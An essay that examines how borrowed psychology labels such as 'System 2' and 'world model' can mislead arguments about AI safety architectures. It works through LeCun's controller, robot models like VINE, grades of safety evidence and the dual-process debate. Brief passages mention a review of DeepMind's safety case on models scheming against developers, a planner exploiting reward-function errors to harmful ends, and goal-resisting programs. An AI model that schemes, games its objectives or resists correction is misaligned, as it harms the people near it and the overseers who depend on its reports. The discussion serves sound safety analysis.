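# How Borrowed Cognitive Science Labels Shape Arguments About AI Safety Architecture

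## What the labels name and what a safety guarantee is

Designers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems often name components after ideas from psychology. A part that searches through possible actions becomes "System 2", after a popular name for slow, deliberate human thinking. A part that predicts what happens next becomes a "world model", a term that comes from the idea that people carry a small model of reality in their heads. Other designs have "instincts" or "empathy". Safety architectures, which are arrangements of components intended to keep an AI system's behaviour within acceptable limits, also use these borrowed labels. This creates a practical problem because a reader may credit the system with a safety property that only the engineering can provide, simply because the human faculty of the same name has that property or seems to.

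### One controller under two sets of names

LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, drew a controller under the heading "System 2". (Yann LeCun is a computer scientist at New York University and at AMI Labs, a company that builds such controllers.) One box turns sensor readings into a compact description of the present situation. Another, the world model, takes that description and a proposed series of actions and predicts the result. A third scores the result against the task, and the controller searches for actions that score well. Later slides add "guardrail" scores for safety. An engineer could draw the same machine with other names on the boxes:

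| First diagram | Second diagram |
|---|---|
| System 2 | Search routine: takes the current state, returns the cheapest action sequence it found |
| Perception | Encoder: takes sensor readings, returns a list of numbers |
| World model | Predictor: takes the numbers for one state and an action, returns the numbers for the next state |
| Task objective | Score: takes the final predicted state, returns its distance from the goal |
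| Guardrail | Penalty: takes a predicted state, returns a high number if the designer wants to avoid it |

Engineers call the search routine a planner, and they call a rule that gives each state or outcome a number to keep low a cost function. In symbols, the planner looks for the actions $a_0, \dots, a_{T-1}$ that minimise

$$C_{\text{task}}(\hat{s}_T) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} C_{\text{guard}}(\hat{s}_t), \qquad \hat{s}_{t+1} = f(\hat{s}_t, a_t),$$

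where $f$ is the predictor and the hat marks a predicted state. Both cost functions work on predictions throughout.

A reader who knows "System 2" from popular psychology is likely to assume that the part with that label in the first diagram is careful, holds impulses in check, and could explain itself if asked. Because of the term "world model", the reader may also assume that the machine understands the world in general, including the parts its designers never showed it. The second diagram supports none of these beliefs. It instead raises the questions of how large the predictor's errors are and which harms the designer forgot to penalise. One of LeCun's own slides supports this more technical reading by tracing world models to optimal control and to the Kelley–Bryson gradient procedure, a calculation method from 1962.

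### Language models, and a label that points both ways

LeCun gives the opposite label, "System 1", to agents built on language models. A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. The program picks a token, appends it and repeats. For an input $x$ and an answer made of the tokens $w_1, \dots, w_k$, the probability of the whole answer is therefore a product with one factor per token:

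$$P(w_1 \mid x) \cdot P(w_2 \mid x, w_1) \cdots P(w_k \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{k-1}).$$

The probabilities come from a neural network, a long calculation with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers, example by example, until the outputs score better on some measure, such as how well they predict real text. Engineers call inputs that differ from the training examples "out of distribution", and good training scores are weak evidence of how well the network will perform on them.

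Many current models write a chain of thought before the final answer, and developers often call this text the model's "thinking" or "reasoning." The text can affect the answer because, in the formula, each token depends on all the tokens before it. But nothing in the formula ensures that the text accurately describes how the network arrived at the answer.

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, calls these same language models "quintessential System 2 machines". LeCun and Roitman largely agree about how the models work but classify them by different criteria. LeCun asks whether a system predicts the effects of an action before taking it, and in his view language-model agents do not. Roitman asks whether a system produces an answer in many sequential steps or in a single pass, and language models take many steps. Each criterion is one of several features that psychologists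 associate with slow thinking. Roitman explicitly uses the terms as an analogy for computational profile and does not claim that networks reproduce human cognition.

### Where the labels come from

The distinction between two kinds of thinking is ancient, but the version AI designers borrowed grew out of laboratory work on reasoning. Peter Wason's first paper on the subject, in 1960, made strong claims for bias and irrationality in a period that favoured rationalist accounts, according to *Reasoning, Biases and Dual Processes*. In 1975 he and Jonathan Evans proposed that two processes lay behind people's failures on a logic puzzle called the selection task. On Roitman's telling, a fast process reacted to the puzzle's surface features and drove the choice, while a slower one attempted logical analysis but often failed to override it. The reasons participants then gave for their choices were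 frequently invented. So in one of the founding studies the slow process made up explanations, which conflicts with the reassuring sense "System 2" has since acquired.

In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013), Evans and Stanovich recall that Keith Stanovich introduced the names "System 1" and "System 2" in 1999 as generic terms, to avoid favouring any one theory. Daniel Kahneman's bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow* brought them to the general public in 2011. By 2013 Evans and Stanovich had both switched to "Type 1" and "Type 2" processing, partly because the older names imply that the brain has exactly two systems, which is one of several points psychologists dispute.

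AI designers had taken up the terms by 2021. *Dual Process Motion Planning* (2026) cites a 2021 paper by Ganapini and colleagues for a design in which a controller arbitrates between fast and slow problem-solvers. LeCun's 2022 architecture had a "Mode 1" and a "Mode 2", which VentureBeat's *Yann LeCun's vision for creating autonomous machines* links to Kahneman's book. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes the architecture's module for "executive control", which sets up the other modules for the task at hand.

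In robotics, the two-model design came before the psychological theory used to explain it. Large models that take in images and text were too slow to steer a robot arm. *OpenHelix* (2025) reports 1 to 3 outputs a second for one with 55 billion parameters, against about 50 for a traditional lightweight controller. Engineers therefore paired a large slow model with a small fast one. A later design, DP-VLA, was the first to bring in dual-process theory, and *OpenHelix* describes the theory's role there as "a personified explanation" of the architecture.

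"World model" has a longer and more complicated history. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Kenneth Craik (1943) held that one of the most fundamental properties of thought is "its power of predicting events". In his example, prediction lets people design a bridge with a sufficient safety factor instead of building one and waiting to see whether it collapses. He suggested that the brain makes predictions using small-scale models of external reality. In *Business World Model*, Pang and Sayama (2026) trace the idea through several fields, including Edward Tolman's 1948 work on rats that seemed to carry a map of their maze, and control engineering research holding that a regulator needs a model of what it regulates.

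Pang and Sayama begin the history of world models in AI with Fikes and Nilsson's 1971 planning program, which searched through a hand-written description of the world. Each action had preconditions and effects. Learned versions followed around 1990, when Jürgen Schmidhuber trained neural networks to predict an environment and Richard Sutton combined a learned model with planning on simulated experience. Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 paper brought the approach into deep learning. CNIL, the French data protection authority, notes in *From language models to world models* a continuing debate over whether "world model" means understanding the world or predicting its future.

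### What sits inside a box called "System 2"

The same label covers very different machines in recent designs. In *Dual Process Motion Planning*, it refers to a solver that applies explicit symbolic reasoning. In *Sophia* (2025), it refers to a language model given a chain-of-thought prompt, and a small program converts the model's output into a single command. In *GR00T N1* (2025), NVIDIA's description of a model for humanoid robots, it refers to a network that reads camera images and an instruction ten times a second, whereas human deliberation is usually said to take seconds to minutes.

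These differences affect whether an overseer can inspect the deliberation. *Sophia*'s System 2 leaves text that an overseer can read, though the text may not be good evidence. *GR00T N1*'s System 2 passes on lists of numbers from a middle layer of its network, which NVIDIA's engineers chose because the model then ran faster and the robot succeeded more often. *Large VLM-based Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey, describes the lack of interpretable intermediate output as typical of dual-system robot models.

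Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations*, built a robot controller called VINE that uses both labels, since its System 2 contains a "learned world model". Given a picture of the scene and an instruction, System 2 proposes subgoals such as "push clock", predicts the scene after each, estimates the chance of success and passes the best sequence to System 1, which moves the arm. An overseer can read that plan, but System 2 finishes its search before the arm starts to move. In the theory that Evans and Stanovich defend, a fast process offers a default response and a slow one may then correct it. In VINE's basic design, the slow system goes first and is no longer searching if something goes wrong during the movement.

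### The parts of a guarantee

If a label cannot establish that a design is safe, the strongest candidate for doing so is a guarantee, a statement that a named property holds with a stated probability whenever listed assumptions hold. The guarantee also has to specify the systems and situations it covers. Each of these parts is easy to misread or leave out.

*ARYA* (2026), a proposal for a world-model architecture, describes a planning method that prevents the system from choosing actions "predicted to violate safety constraints". Read literally, this is a property of the system's predictions. The method can work exactly as described and still allow a harmful action if the predictor misses the harm. To derive a property of outcomes, a designer must add an assumption about the predictor's accuracy.

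The first condition to specify is which system the claim is about. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) concerns a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. Google DeepMind used the safety case to argue that a model lacked the ability to scheme against its developers. The reviewers wanted an account of the whole deployed system, including where its goals come from, where planning occurs and how human and technical controls interact with both. They did not have a sufficient one, so they constructed their own. A model that fails a narrow test of some ability may still have that ability once the developer adds tools, memory and a workflow.

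Few people would demand zero risk. *AI and World Models* (2026) defines "safe" as having a risk below some certified acceptable level, where risk is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. This makes a claim of safety testable in principle, though somebody still has to set the acceptable level and show that a limited number of test cases provides evidence about the rest.

### Four grades of support

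A safety claim may rest on a proof about a mathematical model, a statistical bound, a benchmark result or a design intention, listed here from firmest support to weakest. This order does not reflect coverage, so a proof can cover less of the real world than a modest benchmark does.

VINE comes with a proof. Park and colleagues define a value $V(n)$ for each predicted scene $n$ and show that

$$V(n) = \Pr(\tau_G < \tau_F \mid n),$$

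where $\tau_G$ is the time at which the robot first reaches its goal and $\tau_F$ the time at which it first fails. The argument is short. The robot earns 1 for reaching the goal first and 0 otherwise, and the average of a quantity that is always 1 or 0 is the probability that it is 1. The proof assumes that an episode ends at the first success or failure, and that what happens next depends only on the current scene and not on earlier history.

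The result is certain under those assumptions. However, the robot uses a neural network's estimate of $V$, and the training rule departs from the proof in two ways. It discounts values passed back from later steps, and it penalises estimates that are too low more heavily than estimates that are too high, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. For a final step that succeeds half the time, the estimate that minimises this penalty is 0.7 rather than 0.5. Park and colleagues describe the weighting as a curb on overestimation, but the formula they print has the reverse effect. The scene descriptions also omit exact geometry and contact between objects, so two situations with the same description may turn out differently, which casts doubt on the assumption about history too.

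A statistical bound starts from trials of the real system. Roitman gives the number of independent trials needed to estimate a rate to within $\pm\varepsilon$ at 95 percent confidence, in the worst case, as

$$N \ge \frac{0.9604}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

A margin of error of five percentage points requires 385 trials, and a margin of one point requires 9,604. The formula uses an approximation that is inaccurate for rare events, which are often the ones that matter for safety. A direct calculation can replace it. If 385 trials produce no failures, we can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.8 percent. This bound applies only to conditions like those in the trials, so it no longer applies if the robot moves to a different kitchen or someone chooses inputs to make it fail.

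A benchmark result is a score on a fixed set of tests. In a simulated plug-insertion task, VINE succeeded in 80.0 percent of attempts on familiar layouts and in 42.2 percent when Park and colleagues changed the charger's position, its shape or the colour of the power strip. The best single-part model they compared it with succeeded in 68.9 and 26.7 percent. All the rates reported separately for familiar and changed layouts in this task are multiples of 1/45, allowing for rounding, which is consistent with 45 attempts each. If so, the margin of error around 42.2 percent is about 14 points either way. A score like this can support a bound once the testers state the number of trials and how they chose them. However, it measures task success, which does not distinguish a harmless miss from a collision.

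A design intention states what a component is for. In his slides, LeCun lists "controllable and safe" among the features of the systems AMI Labs is developing and says that guardrail objectives "implement safety constraints". The slides include no failure rate for either claim and no conditions under which it holds. A tester can still use these intentions to decide what to measure, starting with how often a plan with a low predicted guardrail cost leads to harm.

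## How a borrowed name carries a conclusion into a design argument

Few designers would write that a component's name makes it safe. The inference usually hides in a sentence that sounds like plain description, for example "the robot's System 2 catches the mistakes of its System 1". Written out in full, it has four steps:

1. A designer gives a component the name "System 2".
2. In people, System 2 can notice a hasty response and correct it.
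3. The component can therefore notice and correct hasty outputs from the robot's fast component.
4. The robot is therefore less likely to cause harm through a hasty movement.

Step 2 is close to what many psychologists believe, and step 4 follows well enough from step 3, but step 3 does not follow from step 2. The argument moves from the claim that the human faculty can correct hasty responses to the claim that the component can, and the only link it gives between the faculty and the component is their shared name. This is equivocation, because the argument uses one word in two senses and works only if the senses match. To justify step 3, a designer has to test whether the component can correct hasty responses, or find in it whatever produces that ability in the human faculty.

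In the basic design of the robot controller VINE, System 2 stops searching before the arm moves. Step 3 is therefore false for errors that arise during the movement, even if the name suits the component in other ways.

A borrowed name can also alarm readers instead of reassuring them. A reader who learns that a program has "goals" may conclude that it will resent interference, as a person might. The word "goal" is not evidence that a program will resist changes to its goals, though there may be good reasons to expect that it will.

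### When an analogy supports a transfer

Reasoning from a familiar thing to an unfamiliar one is often useful, so reviewers need a standard for judging such arguments rather than a ban on them. The psychologist Dedre Gentner supplied part of that standard in *Structure-Mapping* (1983), which describes an analogy as a mapping from objects in a familiar domain, the base, to objects in a less familiar one, the target. People's knowledge of the base takes several forms. An attribute describes a single object, as in LARGE(x). A relation connects two or more objects, as in COLLIDE(x, y). A higher-order relation connects statements, as in CAUSE[COLLIDE(x, y), STRIKE(y, z)], which means that x's collision with y caused y to strike z.

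On Gentner's account, people who interpret an analogy drop the attributes and try to keep the relations. They prefer relations that belong to a connected system, a preference she calls the systematicity principle. If each base object $b$ corresponds to a target object $t$, a connected pair of relations carries over as a unit:

$$R'\big(R_1(b_i, b_j),\, R_2(b_k, b_l)\big) \;\longrightarrow\; R'\big(R_1(t_i, t_j),\, R_2(t_k, t_l)\big).$$

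Her main example is Ernest Rutherford's comparison of the atom to the solar system, with the nucleus in the place of the sun and the electron in the place of a planet. Nobody concludes that the nucleus is yellow, because colour is an attribute. People do carry over the fact that the sun is more massive than the planet, yet they leave behind the fact that it is hotter, although the two relations have the same form. The difference is that mass belongs to a system with attraction, distance and motion:

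$$F = \frac{G\,m_s m_p}{R^2} = m_p a_p = m_s a_s,$$

where $m_s$ and $m_p$ are the masses of the sun and the planet, $a_s$ and $a_p$ their accelerations, $R$ the distance between them and $G$ a constant. A change to one quantity affects the others. If the planet were the more massive body, the sun would revolve around it. Temperature appears nowhere in the equation.

In nearly every design that uses the labels "System 1" and "System 2", one component is slower than the other. By itself, that relation is like "hotter than". The safety argument requires a connected system in which the fast process produces a response, the slow process detects an error in it, and the detection causes a better response to replace it. A designer who can identify each of these relations in the machine has an analogy in Gentner's sense. If the only shared relation is the difference in speed, the comparison is closer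 to what Gentner calls a mere appearance match, whose explanatory power is "sharply limited".

Gentner's theory describes how people interpret analogies, and even when all the relations match, her rules produce only candidate inferences. Whether to accept a candidate depends on its plausibility in the target, which she treats as "a separate matter". She also found that participants who wrote out interpretations of comparisons such as "A cigarette is like a time bomb" rated as most apt the ones for which they had written the most about relations. An analogy may therefore feel apt because the base offers a rich story, before anyone has checked whether the inference is plausible in the target. Dual-process theory offers such a story, in which impulse is followed by doubt and then correction.

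### Wishful mnemonics

AI researchers had noticed the problem in their own work by 1976, when *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (McDermott, 1976) introduced the term "wishful mnemonics" for one form of it. A mnemonic is the short name a programmer gives to a piece of code. Paine's (2009) short account of the paper, which has the same title, explains that a wishful mnemonic describes what the programmer would like the code to do rather than what it does.

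*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) reprints McDermott's central passage. McDermott wrote that a researcher who names the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is "merely begging the question" and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". He proposed calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether the researcher could convince anyone that G0034 implements some part of understanding. The researcher can still make that claim, but can no longer rely on the name to support it.

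McDermott criticized ordinary names as well as grand ones. Paine notes that McDermott spent three pages on "is a", the link programmers use to record that, for example, a canary is a bird. He admitted to the faults he ridiculed, and ended by saying he had faith that people in other fields would turn out to have equally bad ones.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, revived the point as one of four fallacies that she thinks make predictions about AI overconfident. Her examples include IBM's statement that its Watson program "understands context and nuance in seven languages" and a remark by David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, that AlphaGo "thought it would win" only towards the end of a match. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, records that she regards thinking in analogies as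 natural and even central to intelligence. She objects to unexamined analogies, as when a person hears that a program "reads" texts and assumes that it does something close to human reading.

Mitchell extended the criticism from programs to the tests that measure them. Researchers had named benchmarks, such as the RACE Reading Comprehension Dataset and the General Language Understanding Evaluation, after the skills they hoped to test. By 2021 the best programs had passed the human scores on these, and headlines announced that computers were getting better than people at reading. But the benchmarks tested narrow versions of the skills, and on many of them a program could get the right answers from statistical patterns in the data without having the skill. Language models have since become far more capable, but that does not make the earlier scores good evidence of reading comprehension.

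A test named for what its designers hope it measures is especially problematic in a safety argument. If a team calls a component "System 2" and then reports a high score on a benchmark for "safe reasoning", part of the claim rests on one borrowed name and part of the evidence on another, so a reviewer has to examine the test items as well as the component.

Engineers often reply that such words are only shorthand, since IBM's scientists knew that Watson did not read as people do. Mitchell answers that the shorthand can mislead the public and journalists, and can unconsciously shape how experts think about their own systems. The claim about experts matters more for design arguments, but she cites no experiment for it.

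LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) object to the shorthand reply, among other things, in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*. Polysemy means that one word has several related meanings. They call it strategic when a speaker benefits from a word's everyday meaning while keeping a narrow technical one in reserve. They coin "glosslighting" for evoking the familiar meaning and retreating to the technical one when someone objects. One of their cases is the 2022 paper that popularized chain-of-thought prompting. Its text leaves open whether the network is "actually 'reasoning'", but its title states that the method "Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models".

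LaCroix and colleagues discuss the word "alignment," which in public debate suggests moral harmony between AI systems and human values. In engineering it usually refers to a narrower proxy, such as training a model against a score that predicts which outputs people prefer. A developer can then suggest that its system is ethical while committing only to the proxy. LaCroix and colleagues do not think this requires an intention to deceive, because mixed audiences and institutional rewards can produce the same effect.

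This helps to explain how step 3 can survive review. Readers who take "System 2" in its everyday sense will infer the step, and the designer can truthfully tell a critic that the document never stated it. But using a word that has two senses is not necessarily a mistake. LaCroix and colleagues accept that "agent" has a long and legitimate technical history in reinforcement learning and robotics. A reviewer has to find out which sense the conclusion depends on.

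### Borrowing in both directions

In *Anthropomorphising Machines and Computerising Minds* (2024), the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the neuroscientist Anna Nobre argue that a new science, such as AI, produces results faster than it produces vocabulary, so its members adopt terms from established fields. They call this conceptual borrowing, an idea they take from the political theorist Carl Schmitt, who argued that the main concepts of the modern state were secularized theological concepts. A borrowed term stays connected to the ideas around it in its old field, and those connections can add value, confuse or misguide.

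"Attention" is Floridi and Nobre's clearest case. In psychology, it means prioritising the signals that matter for current behaviour. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, it is a calculation that assigns each word in the input a weight. Floridi and Nobre call the similarities "superficial and negligible", which is perhaps too strong, since both involve some form of selection. The difference still matters for safety. A worker who pays attention to the words "do not open the valve" has normally understood the warning. A large attention weight on the same words is an intermediate number in the model's calculation, and it does not show that the output will be consistent with the warning.

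The name "artificial intelligence" began partly as a way to raise money. John McCarthy recalled in a 1973 debate that he had invented it while seeking funds for a summer study in 1956. He had earlier agreed to a more sober title, "Automata Studies", for a collection of papers, and was disappointed when the papers he received were about automata. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon tried "Complex Information Processing". McCarthy said that name was neutral enough but didn't identify their field, because anyone could say their own information was complex too.

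McCarthy's story shows a drawback of McDermott's remedy. A neutral code works for one loop in one program, where a reader can look up what the loop does, but people would learn nothing from it as the name of a research programme. Floridi and Nobre doubt that anyone can reform technical language by decree, and they expect terms to lose their misleading associations as knowledge improves. "Alcohol" is an encouraging precedent. It comes from an Arabic word for a fine metallic powder that people used as eyeliner, and its origin no longer misleads chemists. Designers still apply "System 2" to very different machines, so its meaning has not yet settled.

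The brain and cognitive sciences have also borrowed terms from computing and information theory, among which Floridi and Nobre list "encoding", "channel" and "parallel processing". In *From Tools to Theories* (1991), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer had earlier explained how this kind of borrowing happens, arguing that psychologists turned the statistical methods they used every day into theories of how the mind works.

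One example concerns how people detect a faint sound. For over a century psychologists had explained detection by a fixed threshold that the sound must exceed. Around 1955 Wilson Tanner and others replaced the threshold with a method that statisticians use to choose between two hypotheses. On their theory, the mind receives a sensory input $x$ and reports a signal when

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{signal and noise})}{p(x \mid \text{noise alone})} > \beta,$$

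where the criterion $\beta$ depends on how costly a false alarm is compared with a miss. Tanner referred to the mind as a "Neyman-Pearson" detector, after the two statisticians who had devised the method.

Another example is Harold Kelley's 1967 theory that people identify causes by a version of the analysis of variance, a technique for judging whether differences between groups are larger than chance would produce. By then, about 70 percent of experimental articles in psychology used that technique. Gigerenzer points out that astronomers in the early nineteenth century used similar tests to throw out faulty observations while keeping the theory. He suggests that a theorist like Kelley, working then, would have described a mind that tests its data against its expectations. Kelley's theory thus reflects how psychologists happened to use the technique.

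In later work, Gigerenzer names both computers and statistics as tools that became theories of mind (*How to Explain Behavior?*), and he and Goldstein discuss the computer case (*Herbert Simon on mind as computer*). Floridi and Nobre quote an early statement of the computer analogy from Ulric Neisser's 1967 book *Cognitive Psychology*, which compared the psychologist's task to finding out how somebody had programmed a computer.

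This history weakens step 2 of the safety argument. Suppose psychologists came to describe deliberation as a search through options partly because they worked with computers that searched. If an engineer then builds a search routine and finds that it resembles human deliberation, the resemblance is partly due to the computers that influenced the psychologists' description. It is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if psychologists had arrived at that description independently.

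### Does wording change judgement?

Borrowed names matter mainly if they affect how readers judge a design. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by giving engineers the same safety document with and without psychological labels. Experiments on other topics suggest that wording can modestly change people's judgement, and that the size of the effect depends on the reader and the task.

In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky asked people to read a short report on crime in an imaginary city and propose a solution. The report described crime either as a beast preying on the city or as a virus infecting it, with the same crime figures in both versions. In the first experiment, with 485 participants, 74 percent of those who read the "beast" version mainly suggested stronger enforcement, compared with 56 percent of those who read the "virus" version. Very few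 participants named the metaphor when asked what had influenced them.

The result has not held up in every test. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) describes four follow-up experiments that added a version of the report without a metaphor. They found no effect of the metaphor on which policies people preferred. Reading any version of the report made people favour enforcement more. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public views of the policy options had shifted since the original study, and they reported the effect again with revised measures. Because the effect is so sensitive to how researchers measure it, it gives little basis for predicting how one label will affect one reader.

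Experiments on scientific jargon are closer to the case of design documents. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Deena Weisberg and colleagues (2008) gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each with a good or a bad explanation. Some explanations also contained a statement about the brain that did nothing to explain the finding. The 81 adults without training in neuroscience and the 22 students taking a neuroscience course rated explanations as more satisfying when they included this statement, but the 48 experts did not. Among the untrained adults, the effect was largest for bad explanations. Elizabeth Bennett and Peter McLaughlin (2024) later combined 60 experiments from 28 publications on the same question and found a small but reliable effect overall, with large differences between studies.

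The experts who resisted were experts in the field that the jargon came from, so their resistance may not count against Mitchell's worry that shorthand misleads specialists. An engineer who reads "System 2" in a design document knows the machine but may know dual-process theory only from a bestseller, and so may respond more like the students.

In *Even Intuitive Thinkers Prefer Deliberative Thinkers*, Raoelison and De Neys (2026) asked 241 participants to rate six profiles of reasoners who relied on either intuition or deliberation and who differed in accuracy. Participants rated the deliberative reasoners higher. If this preference extends to machines, which the study did not examine, people would give a component labeled "System 2" some credit before anyone had measured its accuracy.

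The preference for deliberation has limits. In *Deciding to be authentic*, Oktar and Lombrozo conclude from five preregistered experiments that people favour intuition when authenticity matters, because they see an intuitive choice as truer to the person who makes it. People presumably want care more than authenticity from a robot near a hot stove. But the finding suggests that "deliberate" sounds better in some settings than in others, so a result from one setting may not hold in another.

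### What borrowing has produced

The philosopher Richard Boyd gave the best-known defence of metaphor in science in a 1979 essay, *Metaphor and Theory Change*. He distinguished metaphors that only help to teach a theory from those that help to constitute it. The comparison of atoms to miniature solar systems is a teaching aid, because physicists can state the theory fully without it. Theory-constitutive metaphors express claims that scientists cannot yet state literally. When psychologists began to describe thought as information processing, they did not know exactly which features minds and computers shared. On Boyd's view, the metaphor let them refer to those features before they could define them, and it guided their research into what the features were.

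If Boyd is right, a demand for neutral names can come too early, because a researcher with a promising half-formed idea may have no literal description to replace the metaphor. Gigerenzer offers some support from the history of psychology, although he uses that history to expose the limits of the theories. After the statistical metaphor took hold, researchers asked how they could shift a person's decision criterion, a question that did not arise under the older threshold theory. They also began to count false alarms and misses separately. Tanner and his colleague John Swets conceded that their theory appeared inconsistent with much of the existing data, and then criticised the form of those data.

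AI has its own example in expert iteration, a training method that Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber introduced in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). They compared a neural network that proposes moves in a board game to System 1, and a search that looks ahead through possible moves to System 2. The search starts from the network's suggestions and usually finds better moves. The network then trains to imitate the search, and the improved network guides the next round of searching. If the search visits position $s$ a total of $n(s)$ times and tries move $a$ on $n(s,a)$ of those visits, one version of the method adjusts the network's move probabilities $\pi(a \mid s)$ to reduce

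$$-\sum_a \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s)} \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

This quantity is smallest when the network gives each move the same share of probability as the search gave it visits.

The analogy does well by Gentner's standard because it carries over a connected set of relations. Slow analysis improves fast judgement, much as a chess player's study sharpens intuition, and better judgement makes the next analysis more effective. The designers built these relations into the machine. Their evidence that the method worked also did not depend on the labels. The program learned the board game Hex without human examples and beat MoHex 1.0, a former computer champion, a result that a reader who had never heard of System 1 could check. The win does not establish that the machine has any further property of human deliberation, such as restraint.

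*How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (2025) reviews programs that keep records of their own processing. It sorts the labels in those records into several groups, including labels for the problem at hand, for the functions of the particular program, and for processes in human thought. The review notes that labels borrowed from human thought may have exact technical definitions.

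It also reports an argument for deliberately making a program's picture of itself resemble human psychology. People treat AI agents as human-like anyway, so agents built to resemble humans would be easier to predict, control and work with. Common terms might also let different programs share records. The argument is reasonable, but its benefits depend on actually building the resemblance. A program that uses human terms but works in an unfamiliar way could be harder to predict, because users would expect the wrong things.

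Some writers keep "System 2" as an umbrella term and define it. Roitman, for instance, limits it to a computational profile. With a definition like that, readers can easily see that step 3 needs separate evidence.

Boyd's defence and McDermott's complaint conflict less than they appear to. Boyd is concerned with how researchers find and develop ideas, where a loose comparison can be useful by suggesting experiments. A safety argument comes later, when somebody has to decide whether to let a machine operate near people. By then the designers have a machine to describe, and if they still cannot say without metaphor what a component does, a reviewer should ask why.

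### A substitution test

A dispute over LeCun's 2022 architecture suggests a practical way to apply McDermott's remedy. In an online discussion, one participant argued that a system of this type would be dangerous. Another objected that labels such as "world model" and "critic" (a component that estimates future costs or rewards) were confusing, because each trained part might acquire some of the abilities that the labels assigned to the others. The objector thought it would be better to ignore the names and look at the architecture and the training. The first participant replied that he could call the reward function "function #5829" and the value function "function #6241" and still explain, step by step, why the algorithm would try to kill people, though he would find it annoying.

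The reply is good but limited. The critic's case relied on what each function does in the algorithm, which stays the same under any name. One function scores outcomes, training shapes another to predict those scores, and a planner looks for actions that the second function rates highly. Renaming the functions cannot settle whether the premises are correct or whether they lead to so drastic a conclusion.

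His opponent had a further point that new names do not answer. The training targets for the part that chooses actions and the part that evaluates them refer to each other, so some evaluation may take place inside the first and some planning inside the second. Calling them #5829 and #6241 still suggests two parts with one job each. A useful test therefore has to record what engineers know about each component as well as change its name:

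1. Replace every borrowed label in the argument with an arbitrary code.
2. Beside each code, write down the component's inputs and outputs, how it was trained or programmed, when it runs and what its output can change.
3. Check whether each step of the argument follows from these entries alone.
4. Where a step does not follow, supply evidence about the component or withdraw the conclusion.

The table applies the test to two reassuring arguments and one worrying one.

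| Argument with the label | After substitution | Result |
|---|---|---|
| VINE's System 2 will correct errors while the arm moves | F1 chooses a sequence of subgoals before the arm moves | Fails for the basic design, because F1 is no longer searching |
| The guardrail will prevent harm | F2 adds a cost to predicted states that match its designer's description of harm | Incomplete without evidence that the predictions are accurate and the description covers the harms that matter |
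| The planner will exploit mistakes in the reward function | F3 scores predicted outcomes, and F4 selects the action with the best score it can find | Survives if F3 overrates some bad outcomes and F4 searches widely enough to find them |

The test identifies the claim that still needs evidence. An argument that passes can still be wrong, because the entries beside the codes may be false. If an argument fails, the component may still have the property in question. G0034, for example, might implement some part of understanding.

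Replacing loaded terms also has to stop somewhere, because many ordinary engineering words raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. If F1 "detects errors", a reader may imagine that it recognises whatever a person would count as an error. A sensible place to stop is at a term for which the engineers can state a measurement. With invented figures, "F1 detects errors" might become "F1 raised its alarm in 46 of the 50 trials in which the gripper missed the cup". A reviewer who read that would know to ask about trials in which the gripper crushed the cup.

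## What psychologists dispute about fast and slow thinking

The argument that a robot's "System 2" will catch its hasty mistakes is based on the premise that people can notice and correct a hasty answer by thinking slowly. Most psychologists who study reasoning would accept that this happens, but they disagree about how often, about which of the traits popularly attributed to "System 2" occur together, and about whether fast and slow thinking are two kinds of process or one. A designer who uses the label to support a safety claim relies on one side of these disputes, often without knowing that the matter is disputed.

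### The list of paired attributes

By 2004 Stanovich had counted 23 dual-process theories, many with their own names for the two processes. Psychologists tried to organise these theories by publishing tables of the traits they mentioned. Evans and Stanovich, who had both helped to group the theories this way, included another table in their 2013 defence of dual-process theories, this time separating the traits that define each type of process from those that usually accompany it.

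| Type 1 (intuitive) | Type 2 (reflective) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Does not require working memory | Requires working memory | Defining |
| Autonomous | Cognitive decoupling, mental simulation | Defining |
| Fast | Slow | Correlate |
| High capacity | Limited capacity | Correlate |
| Parallel | Serial | Correlate |
| Nonconscious | Conscious | Correlate |
| Biased responses | Normative responses | Correlate |
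| Contextualized | Abstract | Correlate |
| Automatic | Controlled | Correlate |
| Associative | Rule-based | Correlate |
| Decides from experience | Decides by weighing consequences | Correlate |
| Independent of cognitive ability | Correlated with cognitive ability | Correlate |

Working memory is the small store where a person briefly holds and manipulates information, such as the digits in a mental sum. An autonomous process runs whenever its trigger appears, as when a literate adult sees a word and cannot help reading it. Cognitive decoupling means keeping an imagined situation separate from beliefs about the real one. For example, someone planning a route can work out what would happen if a bridge were closed without coming to believe it is closed.

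Under this definition, LeCun's controller arguably fits part of the "System 2" label, because it scores predicted states while keeping them separate from its description of the present. NVIDIA's GR00T N1 fits the label less well, because its System 2 encodes the current scene and an instruction.

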